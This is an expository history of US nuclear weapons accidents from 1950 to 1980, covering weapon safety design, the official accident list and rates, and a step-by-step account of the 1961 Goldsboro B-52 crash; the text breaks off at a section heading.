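# Nuclear Weapons Accidents as a Safety Record for Hazardous Military Technology

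## How a nuclear weapon is kept from exploding by accident

A nuclear weapons accident is an unplanned event, such as a bomber crash, a fire or a mistaken release, that damages or loses a nuclear weapon or spreads its contents. The United States officially counts 32 such accidents between 1950 and 1980, and the Soviet Union lost several submarines with nuclear weapons aboard. The American weapons burned, broke apart and fell from aircraft, but none produced even a partial nuclear detonation, according to *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998). Plummer and Greenwood both worked at Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that engineers the arming, firing and safety systems of American weapons.

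People who have studied that record draw different conclusions from it. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Broken Arrow Accidents* (2016) quotes Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the Air Force, who called a hydrogen bomb that parachuted intact onto Spanish soil in 1966 "a silent testimonial to the care" of its builders. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group in Washington that publishes declassified documents, holds instead that "the world has been lucky". Judging between these views requires some knowledge of what prevents a crash from causing a nuclear explosion.

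### From high explosive to nuclear yield

Most nuclear weapons work by implosion. A shell of high explosive surrounds a core, or pit, of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. These materials are fissile, meaning their atoms split when neutrons strike them and release more neutrons. At ordinary density, too many neutrons escape through the surface of the core for the splitting to sustain itself. When detonators set off the shell evenly and at the same instant, the blast squeezes the core from all sides, more neutrons strike other atoms before they can escape, and a rapidly growing chain reaction begins. The energy of that reaction is the nuclear yield. In a hydrogen bomb, it also ignites a second, much larger stage.

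A nuclear yield normally requires the whole shell of explosive around the core to go off in step. A fire or a hard landing rarely causes this. It tends to set off the explosive at one spot, and the blast then tears the core apart instead of compressing it. *Nuclear safety* (2023), from the technology blog computer.rip, explains that an electrical fault that fires a single detonator will also destroy the weapon without producing a yield. An accidental nuclear explosion can therefore happen only if the weapon's own electrical system sends a correct firing signal to the detonators, or if the design gives a yield even when the explosive goes off at a single point.

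Engineers call a weapon one-point safe if a detonation at one point in its high explosive is very unlikely to produce a significant nuclear yield. The current American rule allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that such a detonation will give a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT (Office of the Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Nuclear Matters, *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020*, 2020). Weapons did not automatically meet such a standard. In 1957 a test called Pascal-A gave 55 tons, more than 25,000 times the four-pound limit. Citizendium's *One-point safe criterion* lists it as the first test of one-point safety on a fully assembled bomb. The historian Wellerstein notes in *The final switch* (2013) that some American designs ran a real risk of a nuclear yield from one accidental firing.

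Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961), a secret report now partly declassified, describes other designs that were one-point safe only because of a mechanical safing device. If that device operated too early, an accidental detonation of the explosive could produce an unacceptable nuclear yield, even with the electrical system dead. Engineers therefore had to guard the device as carefully as the firing circuit.

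An accident can therefore end in one of three ways:

- **Damage to the weapon.** It breaks, burns or sinks, and its high explosive may even go off, but no plutonium escapes.
- **Plutonium dispersal.** Fire or high explosive turns the plutonium into fine oxide particles that drift downwind. People who inhale them run a risk of cancer, and the land may need a long clean-up. There is no nuclear yield.
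- **Nuclear yield.** This may be small, as in Pascal-A, or it may be the full force of the weapon if the firing system has done its work.

A one-point-safe weapon can still scatter its plutonium across a field. One-point safety also does not prevent a nuclear explosion if a proper firing signal reaches the detonators, because the explosive then goes off as designed.

### Separate cores and sealed pits

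The oldest protection was to leave the weapon incomplete. In August 1945 four B-29 bombers crashed and burned on take-off from the Pacific island of Tinian, the night before the Hiroshima mission. Captain William Parsons, the officer in charge of the bomb, decided to arm it only once his own aircraft was in the air. According to *Comparison of radiation safety and nuclear explosive safety disciplines*, he reasoned that this would rule out a nuclear detonation on Tinian even though he could not guarantee a safe take-off.

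Designers built that precaution into the bombs of the following decade. The fissile material came in a capsule that stayed outside the bomb until a crew member inserted it in the bomb bay in preparation for war. William Stevens, who worked on weapon safety for some thirty years, called this control "absolute, not probabilistic" in his history for Sandia National Laboratories (2022). The one exception he allowed was deliberate, unauthorized action, and even that was difficult because the military would first have had to get a capsule from a civilian agent of the Atomic Energy Commission.

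In May 1957, a B-36 bomber on its way to Kirtland Air Force Base accidentally dropped a Mark 17, a ten-megaton hydrogen bomb, through its closed bomb-bay doors near Albuquerque. The high explosive went off and dug a crater 12 feet deep and 25 feet wide. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports only one casualty, a cow. There was no nuclear explosion because the bomb's plutonium was elsewhere in the aircraft.

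Some later bombs carried a motor-driven mechanism that inserted the capsule during flight, so the core and the explosive travelled in the same casing, a little apart. Stevens judged this arrangement highly safe but no longer absolutely safe, and the safety margin shrank as designers put more fissile material into the pits.

Sealed-pit weapons, which kept the core permanently inside the explosive, arrived in the second half of the 1950s. Sandia Corporation gave three reasons for the change. The design used scarce fissile material more efficiently. The growing stockpile was placing a heavy maintenance and training load on the armed services, who wanted "wooden bombs" that could sit on a shelf and need almost nothing before use. Soviet delivery systems had also cut the warning that American commanders could expect, so part of the stockpile had to be ready within minutes, which was too little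 time to fetch and insert capsules.

A sealed-pit weapon holds everything it needs for a nuclear explosion from the day it leaves the factory, so safety became a matter of keeping the probability of an accidental explosion low. According to Stevens, the agencies eventually set the limit at one nuclear detonation per million exposures to an accident, but the earliest sealed-pit weapons had to meet only limits between one in 20,000 and one in 100,000. The sealed pit also meant that any serious crash or fire could disperse plutonium.

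Senior officials were slow to understand this. Documents in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) show that early in 1958 President Eisenhower and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reassured the British prime minister about weapon safety without knowing that the new design was about to enter service. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, pointed out that a crash could now scatter plutonium beyond the reach of the blast and might force an evacuation. The Joint Chiefs answered that "four separate control mechanisms" made an accidental nuclear detonation a "negligible factor". A few months later an officer told Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero".

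### The arming sequence

Those control mechanisms were mostly electrical. Detonators need a strong high-voltage pulse, and a weapon in storage has none to give them. It can produce one only after a series of switches has closed, each in response to a different condition. For an air-dropped hydrogen bomb of about 1960, the published safety histories give an order roughly like this:

1. A crew member turns a control in the aircraft from "safe" to "arm". A 28-volt signal drives a small motor in the bomb, which closes the arm/safe switch.
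2. The bomb falls away, pins or rods pull out of it, and an internal generator starts to supply power.
3. Pressure switches close when the air around the bomb matches the expected height.
4. A parachute opens and a timer runs, which gives the aircraft a chance to get clear.
5. Batteries inside the bomb activate and supply the voltage for firing.
6. A fuze sends the firing signal, at a set height or on impact with the ground.

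If the arm/safe switch is still at "safe", the signal in the last step should go nowhere.

The engineers reasoned that stray electricity was unlikely to meet all these conditions at once. Sandia Corporation lists some of the principles. Energy should be stored in a form that the detonators cannot use until it is converted. Critical parts should need far more energy than a stray signal is likely to carry. Some signals should take effect only if they arrive in the right order, and at least two arming functions should have independent sources.

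But several of the steps were meant to keep a bomb from going off too close to the crew that had just dropped it, which concerned Sandia earlier than accidental nuclear detonation did. A device that arms a bomb because it is falling works well for that purpose, but is much less useful when an aircraft breaks up. In *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, Weaver asks how a pressure switch could distinguish an accidental drop from a deliberate one. The motor-driven arm/safe switch was vulnerable because bombers had 28-volt wiring throughout, and a short circuit in a crash could put that voltage on the switch without anyone touching the control.

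Engineers use the term "abnormal environments" for conditions that a weapon meets only in an accident, such as fire, crushing, impact and lightning. The weapon does not have to work afterwards, but it must stay safe. Early safety analysts assumed that solder would melt in a fire and break the circuit, or that a short circuit to ground would disable the bomb. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, says that these assumptions had no technical basis. Later tests showed that wiring and circuit boards behaved unpredictably, which led Sandia to pair switches that survive an accident with parts that reliably fail in one.

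### Always and never

The military wants a nuclear weapon that always detonates when ordered and never otherwise, which Weaver calls the "Always/Never" problem. These goals conflict because any part that blocks an accidental firing can also jam and make the weapon fail in an ordered attack.

Making a weapon less likely to explode by accident can also make it less likely to work when intended. Suppose, for illustration, that a switch fails to close once in every thousand times that it should, and closes by itself in one accident out of a thousand. If two such switches are wired in series, so that current has to pass through both, the chance of an accidental path drops to one in a million, but the chance of a dud doubles to about one in 500. If they are wired in parallel, so that current can pass through either, the chance of a dud drops to one in a million, but the chance of an accidental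 path doubles to about one in 500. These figures assume that the switches fail independently, which may not be true if a fire heats both at once.

The first designers strongly favored "always". They had fissile material for only a few bombs, and they aimed for no more than one dud in 50,000 uses. Some parts were ordinary commercial or military goods, including clock timers from household ovens, so the designers duplicated components to make sure at least one of each would work. Stevens reports that a committee relaxed the reliability goal by several orders of magnitude in the early 1950s, once fissile material was more plentiful.

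Safety and reliability were still in conflict in the late 1950s. When Sandia's engineers proposed extra sensing switches for missile warheads, the Army objected that another switch would hurt reliability. The engineers' name for the devices, "goofproofers," also drew an objection from Air Force officers, who replied that they had no "goof off" personnel, according to Stevens's account, as recounted by the National Security Archive. General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bomber force, wrote in 1959 of finding "a point of balance" between safety on one side and reliability and quick reaction on the other.

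Sandia Corporation disputed that every gain in safety must reduce readiness. Its engineers argued that a commander may be able to keep a safer weapon at higher readiness. That is a fair point about design, but it also means that better safety can lead to more exposure to accidents.

The frankest account of the conflict between safety and readiness is a Sandia study from February 1959, apparently by a young physicist named Carl Carlson. He thought a spontaneous detonation very unlikely. But he wrote that as long as weapons had to be ready for use, safety was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages", and designers had to give up some safety to have useful weapons at all. The National Security Archive notes that he found this uncomfortable. He also listed the danger that somebody might mistake an accident for the start of a nuclear war.

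### Alert, custody and the words for accidents

Airborne alert put sealed-pit weapons at risk more often than any other practice. The Strategic Air Command, the Air Force organization that flew the nuclear bombers, feared that a surprise attack would destroy its aircraft on the ground, so it kept some bombers in the air around the clock with complete weapons aboard. In the 1960s this operation was called Chrome Dome. The flights were so long that the bombers had to refuel from tanker aircraft in flight. Other bombers stood on ground alert, loaded and waiting near the runway. The Air Force ended airborne alert in January 1968, the day after a bomber crashed near Thule, Greenland.

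Many older bombs were still in service in 1961. They had been very safe as long as the core was kept out, but bombs on alert had to have the core installed. This removed their main protection, and they had less built-in safety than newer weapons.

Keeping weapons on alert also changed the meaning of custody, which covers the physical possession of weapons and the responsibility for moving, guarding and maintaining them. When cores were kept separate, civilians could hold them while the military held the rest of the bomb. A sealed-pit weapon cannot be divided this way, so whoever holds it has a complete bomb. A two-man rule, which forbade anyone to be alone with a weapon, replaced some of the protection that divided custody had provided. Bombers later received an additional cockpit switch so that a second crew member had to confirm the intent to release a nuclear bomb.

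The American military uses code terms to classify nuclear weapons incidents by severity. A broken arrow is an accident that involves a nuclear weapon or component but creates no risk of war. A nucflash is a possible detonation or other grave event that could lead to war. An empty quiver is the theft, seizure or loss of a weapon. The less serious categories are the bent spear, a significant incident short of an accident, and the dull sword, a lesser safety deficiency.

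The formal definition of an accident is broad. The version Donnell reproduces includes nuclear detonation, the burning or non-nuclear detonation of a weapon, radioactive contamination, loss of a weapon "including jettisoning", and any public hazard, "actual or implied". It covers both a crew dropping a bomb without its core into the sea and a burning aircraft spreading plutonium over the countryside.

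## How many accidents there were

The official count is 32 accidents, from the Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980*, current as of April 1981. Researchers from the Defense and Energy departments compiled the summaries in the months after a missile exploded in its silo at Damascus, Arkansas, in September 1980. They searched the available records of the armed services and the weapons agencies for events that met the definition of an accident then in force.

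The table below classifies the accidents. The summaries often mention that a core was absent but never mention a sealed pit, so the table counts a core as installed unless there is some sign it was absent. "No" in the last column means the summary reports no contamination. The summaries rarely name the contaminating material, and the Department of Defense describes only the Palomares and Thule accidents as spreading nuclear material widely. The department also withheld most overseas locations. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981), an annotated reprint from the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group led by retired officers, supplies some of them.

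| Date | Place | Carrier | Phase of operation | Core installed | High explosive detonated | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 1950 | Off British Columbia | B-36 bomber | Flight, jettisoned | No | Yes | No |
| Apr 1950 | Manzano Base, New Mexico | B-29 bomber | Just after take-off | No | No, burned | No |
| Jul 1950 | Lebanon, Ohio | B-50 bomber | Flight | No | Yes | No |
| Aug 1950 | Fairfield-Suisun, California | B-29 bomber | Take-off | No | Yes | No |
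| Nov 1950 | Over water, abroad | B-50 bomber | Flight, jettisoned | No | Yes | No |
| Mar 1956 | Mediterranean | B-47 bomber | Flight, lost | No, cores only | No | No |
| Jul 1956 | Lakenheath, England | Storage | Bomber hit the store | No | No | No |
| May 1957 | Kirtland, New Mexico | B-36 bomber | Approach, fell out | No | Yes | Trace |
| Jul 1957 | Atlantic | C-124 transport | Flight, jettisoned | No | No | No |
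| Oct 1957 | Homestead, Florida | B-47 bomber | Take-off | No | Yes, in part | No |
| Jan 1958 | Probably Sidi Slimane, Morocco | B-47 bomber | Ground, alert exercise | Yes | No | Local |
| Feb 1958 | Off Tybee, Georgia | B-47 bomber | Flight, jettisoned | No | No | No |
| Mar 1958 | Mars Bluff, South Carolina | B-47 bomber | Flight, fell out | No | Yes | No |
| Nov 1958 | Dyess, Texas | B-47 bomber | Take-off | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
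| Nov 1958 | Chennault, Louisiana | B-47 bomber | Ground | Yes | No | Local |
| Jan 1959 | Pacific base | F-100 fighter | Ground, alert exercise | No | No | No |
| Jul 1959 | Barksdale, Louisiana | C-124 transport | Take-off | Disputed | No | Local |
| Sep 1959 | Pacific, off Washington and Oregon | P-5M patrol aircraft | Flight, lost | No | No | No |
| Oct 1959 | Hardinsburg, Kentucky | B-52 bomber | Refueling in flight | Yes | No | No |
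| Jun 1960 | McGuire, New Jersey | BOMARC missile | Ready for launch | Yes | No | Local |
| Jan 1961 | Goldsboro, North Carolina | B-52 bomber | Airborne alert | Yes | No | No |
| Mar 1961 | Yuba City, California | B-52 bomber | Flight | Yes | No | No |
| Nov 1963 | Medina, Texas | Storage | Disassembly | No, parts only | Yes | Local |
| Jan 1964 | Cumberland, Maryland | B-52 bomber | Ferry flight | Yes | No | No |
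| Dec 1964 | Ellsworth, South Dakota | Minuteman missile | On alert, repair | Yes | No | No |
| Dec 1964 | Bunker Hill, Indiana | B-58 bomber | Ground, alert exercise | Yes | No | Local |
| Oct 1965 | Wright-Patterson, Ohio | C-124 transport | Ground, refueling | No, parts only | No | Local |
| Dec 1965 | Pacific | A-4 attack aircraft | Aboard a carrier | Yes | No | No |
| Jan 1966 | Palomares, Spain | B-52 bomber | Refueling in flight | Yes | Yes | Wide |
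| Jan 1968 | Thule, Greenland | B-52 bomber | Airborne alert | Yes | Yes | Wide |
| Spring 1968 | Atlantic | Submarine | At sea | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Sep 1980 | Damascus, Arkansas | Titan II missile | Maintenance | Yes | No | No |

Bombers carried the weapons or cores in 20 of the 32 accidents, and other aircraft carried them in six. Fifteen of those 26 accidents happened in flight, five during or just after take-off, and six on the ground or aboard ship. Three of those six happened during alert exercises, in which crews practiced taking off quickly.

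Sixteen of the 32 accidents involved weapons without a core in place, or only parts of weapons. In Drollette's *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023), Schlosser, a journalist who wrote a history of nuclear weapons accidents, likewise says that 16 of the listed accidents could not have led to a nuclear detonation. The count would be 17 if it included the accident at Barksdale, where the weapon that burned had no core, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Broken Arrows* (2011).

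The high explosive detonated in 11 accidents, including Thule, where the official summary mentions only fire. In seven of them the bomb had no core, so the blast scattered no plutonium. One of the seven was at Mars Bluff, where a B-47 accidentally dropped a bomb into Walter Gregg's garden. The explosion virtually destroyed his house and slightly injured him and five members of his family. The Air Force later paid them $54,000.

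Reese's *DoD nuclear mishaps*, a text for a military medical course, traces this accident and the similar one at Kirtland to the bomb racks. Crews removed the racks' safety pins for take-off and landing so they could jettison a bomb in an emergency. With the pins out, a single fault in the rack could release the weapon. After Mars Bluff, the Air Force ordered crews to lock their bombs in. The Center for Defense Information notes that this made accidental drops less likely but increased the hazard if the aircraft crashed. Later racks had a lock that the crew could open in flight and that stayed shut if it failed.

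A month before Mars Bluff, a B-47 collided with a fighter near Savannah, Georgia. The bomber's crew tried three times to land but could not slow down enough, so they dropped their bomb, which had no core, into the water off Tybee Beach. Divers searched three square miles until April 1958 but did not find it.

In July 1956, a B-47 with no weapons aboard slid off the runway at Lakenheath into a store holding three Mark 6 bombs, each with about 8,000 pounds of high explosive. The crash killed the four crewmen. An explosion could have killed people nearby and scattered natural uranium, but not plutonium, because there were no cores in the bombs or anywhere in the building. The accident's reputation is more frightening than these facts support. The Center for Defense Information, for example, quotes a retired general who thought that part of eastern England might "have become a desert".

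The missile accident at Ellsworth in December 1964 involved a complete warhead. Two airmen were repairing the silo's security system when a small rocket fired below the re-entry vehicle, the casing that carries the warhead back through the atmosphere. The vehicle fell about 75 feet to the silo floor. *Report of Minuteman Accident Involving a Mk 11 Re-entry Vehicle* (Petersen, 1965) states that the vehicle contained a Mark 56 warhead. The impact tore off the section with the batteries, which left the warhead without power.

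### How the official list grew

Published accounts disagree about the earlier lists. *How Many Broken Arrows?* (Maggelet and Oskins, 2014) gives 17 accidents for the first list in 1968, 27 by 1977 and 32 in 1980. But according to the Department of Defense's own text, the Air Force released 26 summaries in 1977, and officials wrote a twenty-seventh after the Damascus explosion. The total therefore reached 27 in late 1980, not by 1977.

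The compilers then added five more: a bomb jettisoned over water in November 1950, the loss of the Navy's P-5M in 1959, the Medina explosion, the A-4 that rolled off an aircraft carrier, and the submarine. Only the first was an Air Force accident. The 1977 list had covered only the Air Force, though later readers often took it for a national list.

The 1968 figure of 17 is harder to reconcile. The 1981 text marks 12 of its accidents as also on the 1968 list and names two others that the compilers dropped, which makes 14. According to the Center for Defense Information, a newspaper report on the 1968 list also mentioned a B-36 that dropped a bomb near Kirtland in 1956, probably the May 1957 accident under the wrong year. That leaves two of the 17 unexplained.

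The two events removed from the list show how officials distinguished accidents from lesser incidents. In 1963 a small rocket fired on a Titan missile near Moses Lake, Washington, but the missile and its warhead were undamaged. In 1966 a nuclear warhead separated from a Navy missile at Mayport, Florida, and fell about eight feet. The warhead was only dented, so the compilers called this a "significant incident" rather than an accident.

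### Accidents, incidents and missing events

In this usage, an incident is a mishap whose consequences do not meet the official definition of an accident. That definition does not depend on how close a weapon came to detonating.

In 1962, ground crews unloaded four Mark 28 hydrogen bombs from an aircraft at an overseas base and found the arm/safe switches in the armed position. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes a seven-month investigation that traced the fault to a loose nut, which had connected an unused heating circuit to an arming line and bypassed the cockpit control. The Department of Defense did not class this as an accident, because nothing had burned, broken or gone missing.

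Other omissions are hard to explain even by the official definition. In January 1959, an F-100 fighter on a Pacific base dropped its fuel tanks as the pilot started the engine, and the fuel caught fire. The list includes this accident, although the weapon had no core. It omits an accident at Lakenheath in January 1961, when the same thing happened to an F-100. Schlosser found a declassified record showing that the flames there engulfed a Mark 28 hydrogen bomb before firefighters put them out. He attributes the omission to the accident's location overseas, where both governments could deny it. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the list includes three accidents at unnamed foreign bases.

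The list also leaves out the four failed Thor missile launches in 1962 at Johnston Island in the Pacific, which the United States was using for high-altitude nuclear tests. Maggelet and Oskins note that the Department of Defense told the press about at least two of the failures at the time, and they do not know why the list omits them. One possible reason is that the 1981 text covers "operational weapons", which may exclude warheads launched for a test.

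Maggelet and Oskins put the American total near 66. They use a 1957 definition that counts major mechanical damage to a weapon as an accident even if nothing burned, exploded or leaked. Their table of extra accidents has 28 entries, including two lightning strikes on missiles, several dropped bombs and a fire aboard a destroyer off Vietnam. Adding the official 32, the four Thor failures and two unexploded test devices in Nevada that they also mention gives 66, although they do not show this sum. Some entries give little detail, such as one for an unidentified bomb released on an unknown date.

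A much larger number, 1,200, often appears without its source. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents*, for example, attributes it only to "a study in the 1970's". The number comes from a study of abnormal environments that Sandia commissioned after creating a nuclear safety department in 1968. The study found that at least 1,200 weapons had been in "significant" incidents and accidents between 1950 and March 1968.

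The study counted weapons, so the figure is not comparable with a count of 32 events. For instance, a lightning strike on a transport aircraft carrying nine warheads was one event but counted as nine weapons. The official accidents up to March 1968 involved about 45 weapons, excluding loose parts. So for every weapon in an official accident, about 25 others were in significant incidents or unlisted accidents.

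Schlosser obtained a 225-page Defense Department document that lists about 1,000 accidents and incidents between July 1957 and March 1967, or roughly 100 a year. Many were trivial, such as when a warhead tipped off a truck and fell four feet. Most of the 32 accidents in the official count plainly belong on any list of serious accidents, so Schlosser goes too far in calling that figure "completely arbitrary". But it measures damage and loss, and is a poor guide to how often something went wrong with a weapon's arming system.

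### Accidents per year and per weapon-year

An accident rate requires a measure of exposure. One weapon held for one year is one weapon-year, so a decade's exposure in weapon-years is the sum of its yearly stockpile totals. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives the totals up to 1961. Later totals were secret until a 2010 fact sheet, *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, published them. The Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) repeats them.

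| Period | Accidents | Accidents per year | Weapon-years | Accidents per 10,000 weapon-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–59 | 19 | 1.9 | 35,750 | 5.3 |
| 1960–69 | 12 | 1.2 | 274,685 | 0.44 |
| 1970–79 | 0 | 0 | 262,257 | 0 |
| 1980 | 1 | 1.0 | 24,104 | 0.41 |
| 1950–80 | 32 | 1.0 | 596,796 | 0.54 |

The 1950s had 19 accidents in 35,750 weapon-years, a rate of 0.00053, or one accident for about every 1,900 weapon-years. The 1960s had 12 in 274,685 weapon-years, a rate of 0.000044, or one for about every 22,900. The rate fell to a twelfth of what it had been, mostly because the stockpile grew. The number of accidents fell by only about a third, while weapon-years rose almost eightfold.

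The accidents were also spread less evenly than the decade averages suggest. Five happened in 1950, although the stockpile held only 299 weapons at the end of that year. The list has none for the next five years. Twenty-six of the remaining 27 fall between March 1956 and the spring of 1968.

There were 276,011 weapon-years from 1956 to 1968 and 289,809 from 1969 to 1979, but the first period had 26 official accidents and the second had none. At the earlier rate, the second period would have had about 27. A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance, and the number of weapons cannot explain it. The military must have changed either how it handled its weapons or how it classified mishaps.

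### Bombers and flying

The military had certainly changed how it handled its weapons. A missile warhead spends most of its time in a silo, while a bomb aboard an aircraft goes through take-off, landing and sometimes mid-air refueling, close to thousands of gallons of fuel. Missiles account for three of the 32 accidents, and all three began with a fault or mistake involving a stationary missile. The Army, which also held nuclear weapons, has no accidents on the list.

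The end of airborne alert in 1968 only partly explains the quiet decade that followed. The Department of Defense attributes most of the aircraft accidents to airborne alert and to flights that moved weapons between bases. According to the sources, the bombers at Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule were on airborne alert. Even if those at Hardinsburg and Yuba City are included, airborne alert was involved in only five of the 32 accidents. Eight others involved the B-47, which the Air Force retired in 1965.

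The decline also began before airborne alert ended. Stevens dates the fall in the accident rate of sealed-pit weapons to 1961. If Barksdale is included, the table lists seven accidents with these weapons in the 28 months up to March 1961 and seven more in the rest of the decade.

The Center for Defense Information calls the B-47 the most accident-prone of the nuclear systems on the list, because it has the most entries. But in 1959 the United States had 1,366 B-47s and only 488 B-52s. The B-47's eight accidents amount to one for every 171 aircraft, and the B-52's six amount to one for every 81. By this rough measure the B-52 had the worse record, though it also stayed in service longer.

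Accidents per flight or per flight hour with nuclear weapons aboard would be a better measure than either. The rate per weapon-year counts a bomb in a guarded store the same as one on a plane over the Arctic, so it would fall if flights became rarer, even if each flight was as dangerous as before. A rate per flight would show whether flying with nuclear weapons became safer or the Air Force did less of it.

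The published sources do not give the number of such flights. The Center for Defense Information gives a range of six to 50 B-52s for Chrome Dome, but also says that as many as 50 to 70 were in the air at all times in the early 1960s. Six B-52s in the air at all times from January 1961 to January 1968 would have flown about 370,000 hours, and 70 would have flown about 4.3 million. With four accidents, counting Yuba City, the rate could be anywhere from one per 92,000 flight hours to one per 1.1 million.

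### What secrecy does to the count

The Department of Defense normally neither confirms nor denies that nuclear weapons are at a particular place. After an accident, officials decided whether to mention the weapon based on the risk of public danger or alarm. The public first learned of some accidents from the 1981 summaries, according to Unredacted (2013), the National Security Archive's blog. The entry for the USS *Scorpion*, a submarine that sank in May 1968 with two nuclear torpedoes, stated only that the details remained classified. The Navy declassified some information about the sinking in 1993.

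The Department of Defense considered it "possible but not likely" that its list omitted an early accident. Other evidence suggests that early records were poor. The services reported few mishaps until 1959, and about 130 a year after that. *Newsweek*, as quoted by the Center for Defense Information, wrote that after President Kennedy took office in 1961, he was told of more than 60 accidents since the Second World War. The official list has 21 through the Goldsboro accident, four days into his presidency. If the records are least complete for the early years, the true accident rate fell even more steeply than the table shows.

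Secrecy also kept the record from people who needed it. When Schlosser showed the 225-page document to Stevens and Bob Peurifoy, the leading safety engineers at Sandia during the Cold War, neither had seen it before, and many of the events in it were new to them. Even less is known about accidents in other countries, and the known Soviet ones are mostly submarine losses.

The American record is hardest to check for the 1970s, a decade in which the official list has no accidents. Schlosser's document stops in March 1967 and the Sandia study a year later, so no published count of incidents covers those years. A Navy summary of its own nuclear weapons accidents, with versions dated 1975 to 1977, might have helped. The Black Vault, a website that publishes released government records, requested the summary in 2009. Officials agreed to waive the fees and review it for release, but in March 2015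 the website learned that the summary had been shredded.

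## Goldsboro, 1961: a bomb stopped by one switch

The official list records Goldsboro as a bomber crash with two weapons aboard, no detonation and no contamination. Other accidents on the list did far more damage to the bombs. Goldsboro is better known than most of them because investigators found that one bomb, which had landed almost intact, had completed nearly every step of its arming sequence.

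### The crash

The aircraft was a B-52G from Seymour Johnson Air Force Base in North Carolina, on a 24-hour airborne alert flight off the Atlantic coast. Nine days earlier, the Strategic Air Command had doubled these flights to 12 a day. The bomber carried eight men and two Mark 39 Mod 2 hydrogen bombs, one behind the other in separate bays. Both were sealed-pit weapons with a yield of about 3.8 megatons each, 250 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb according to Hancock's *Brush with Catastrophe* (2021).

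*Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (Bickelman, 1961) is one of the earliest accounts. Bickelman worked for Sandia and reached the base late on the day of the crash. He reports that the tanker's crew noticed a leak in the bomber's right wing during refueling over the Atlantic. Controllers told the pilot to stay over the ocean and burn off excess fuel. The leak then became a rupture, and the aircraft lost 37,000 pounds of fuel in about two minutes.

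The pilot still had control, so the controllers called him in to land. At about 10,000 feet he began a simulated landing, the normal way to check that a damaged aircraft would still respond. He lost control during the simulated landing, and all or part of the right wing came off. Five men ejected and a sixth climbed out through the top hatch. One of the six did not survive his landing, and two others died in the aircraft.

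The survivors reported that both bombs were still aboard when they left, with every switch at "safe". The bomber then broke apart. Both bombs tore loose as it fell, and the wreckage came down along a mile and a half of farmland at about 12:30 a.m. on 24 January.

Bickelman lists the precautions the Air Force required on these flights. Seals kept the bomb racks locked and held two cockpit controls at "safe". Safing pins blocked the rods that would start each bomb's generator when the bomb fell. He does not suggest that the crew had broken any of these rules.

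### The two bombs, step by step

To drop a bomb deliberately, the crew first pulled out its safing pins with a lanyard that ran to the crew compartment. As the bomb fell away, the arming rods slid out of it and started the generator. The table shows what happened to both bombs from that point, combining Bickelman's findings with those of Ross Speer, who observed the investigation for the Atomic Energy Commission.

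| Arming step | Weapon 1 | Weapon 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Crew sets the cockpit controls to "arm" | Not completed | Not completed |
| Safing pins come out | Completed | Completed |
| Arming rods come out and start the generator | Completed | Completed |
| Low-voltage battery fires | Completed | Completed |
| Pressure switch closes | Completed | In part |
| Parachute opens | Completed | Not completed |
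| Timer runs for 42 seconds | Completed | Not completed, stopped after 12 to 15 seconds |
| High-voltage battery fires | Completed | Not completed |
| Arm/safe switch closes its contacts | Not completed | Not completed, though the indicator showed "arm" |
| High-voltage safing switch closes | Not completed | Not completed, destroyed on impact |
| Firing set charges | Not completed | Not completed |
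| Impact fuze in the nose operates | Completed | Completed |
| Detonators fire | Not completed | Not completed |

Weapon 1 left the rear bay at about 9,000 feet. The holes for its safing pins were undamaged, so Bickelman inferred that the pins had slid out lengthwise, much as if a crew member had pulled them. He concluded that the aircraft's break-up had pulled on the lanyard. From then on the bomb operated as it would in an attack. The generator fired the low-voltage battery and started the timer, the pressure switch closed, and the parachute opened. After 42 seconds, the timer set off the high-voltage battery, which could supply 2,500 volts.

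The impact fuze then worked when the nose struck the ground. It should have discharged the firing set, a bank of capacitors that delivers the pulse to the detonators, but the capacitors were empty. The high-voltage battery could charge them only through the high-voltage safing switch. That switch needed current through the arm/safe switch to close, and the arm/safe switch was set to "safe".

Searchers found the bomb standing upright with its nose 18 inches into the soil and its parachute in the trees. A disposal team took it apart the same day. If it had exploded, the ground-level blast would have thrown up large amounts of radioactive debris. Wellerstein estimated that hazardous fallout could have covered tens of thousands of square miles, with fatal levels over nearly a thousand of them.

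Weapon 2 came out of the forward bay with its rack, which turned up near the tail of the aircraft with a large piece of the airframe still attached. The bomb's sequence began once it separated from the rack, perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 feet above the ground. The parachute's release mechanism operated, but the parachute did not open, and investigators could not explain why. The bomb hit the ground with about half a minute left on its timer, and the high-voltage battery never fired. Without it, the bomb could not set off its detonators, whatever the position of its arm/safe switch.

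The impact left a crater five feet deep and nine feet across. The first people on the scene assumed the high explosive had detonated at a single point. Bickelman ruled this out after diggers found the bomb's parts together in the hole.

The diggers took several days to reach the arm/safe switch and were alarmed to find its indicator at "arm". Engineers at Sandia took the switch apart and concluded that the impact had turned the indicator and broken the rotating parts loose, but that the electrical contacts had never moved to the armed position.

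At the end of January, crews recovered the bomb's first stage, with its core, about 20 feet underground. They never found the second stage, which contained highly enriched uranium. Diggers found much of the casing at about 15 feet, so Hancock's statement that the bomb buried itself more than 180 feet deep can apply only to the missing stage. In 1962, the government paid the landowner $1,000 for a permanent right to forbid digging below five feet at the site.

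### Which bomb and which switch

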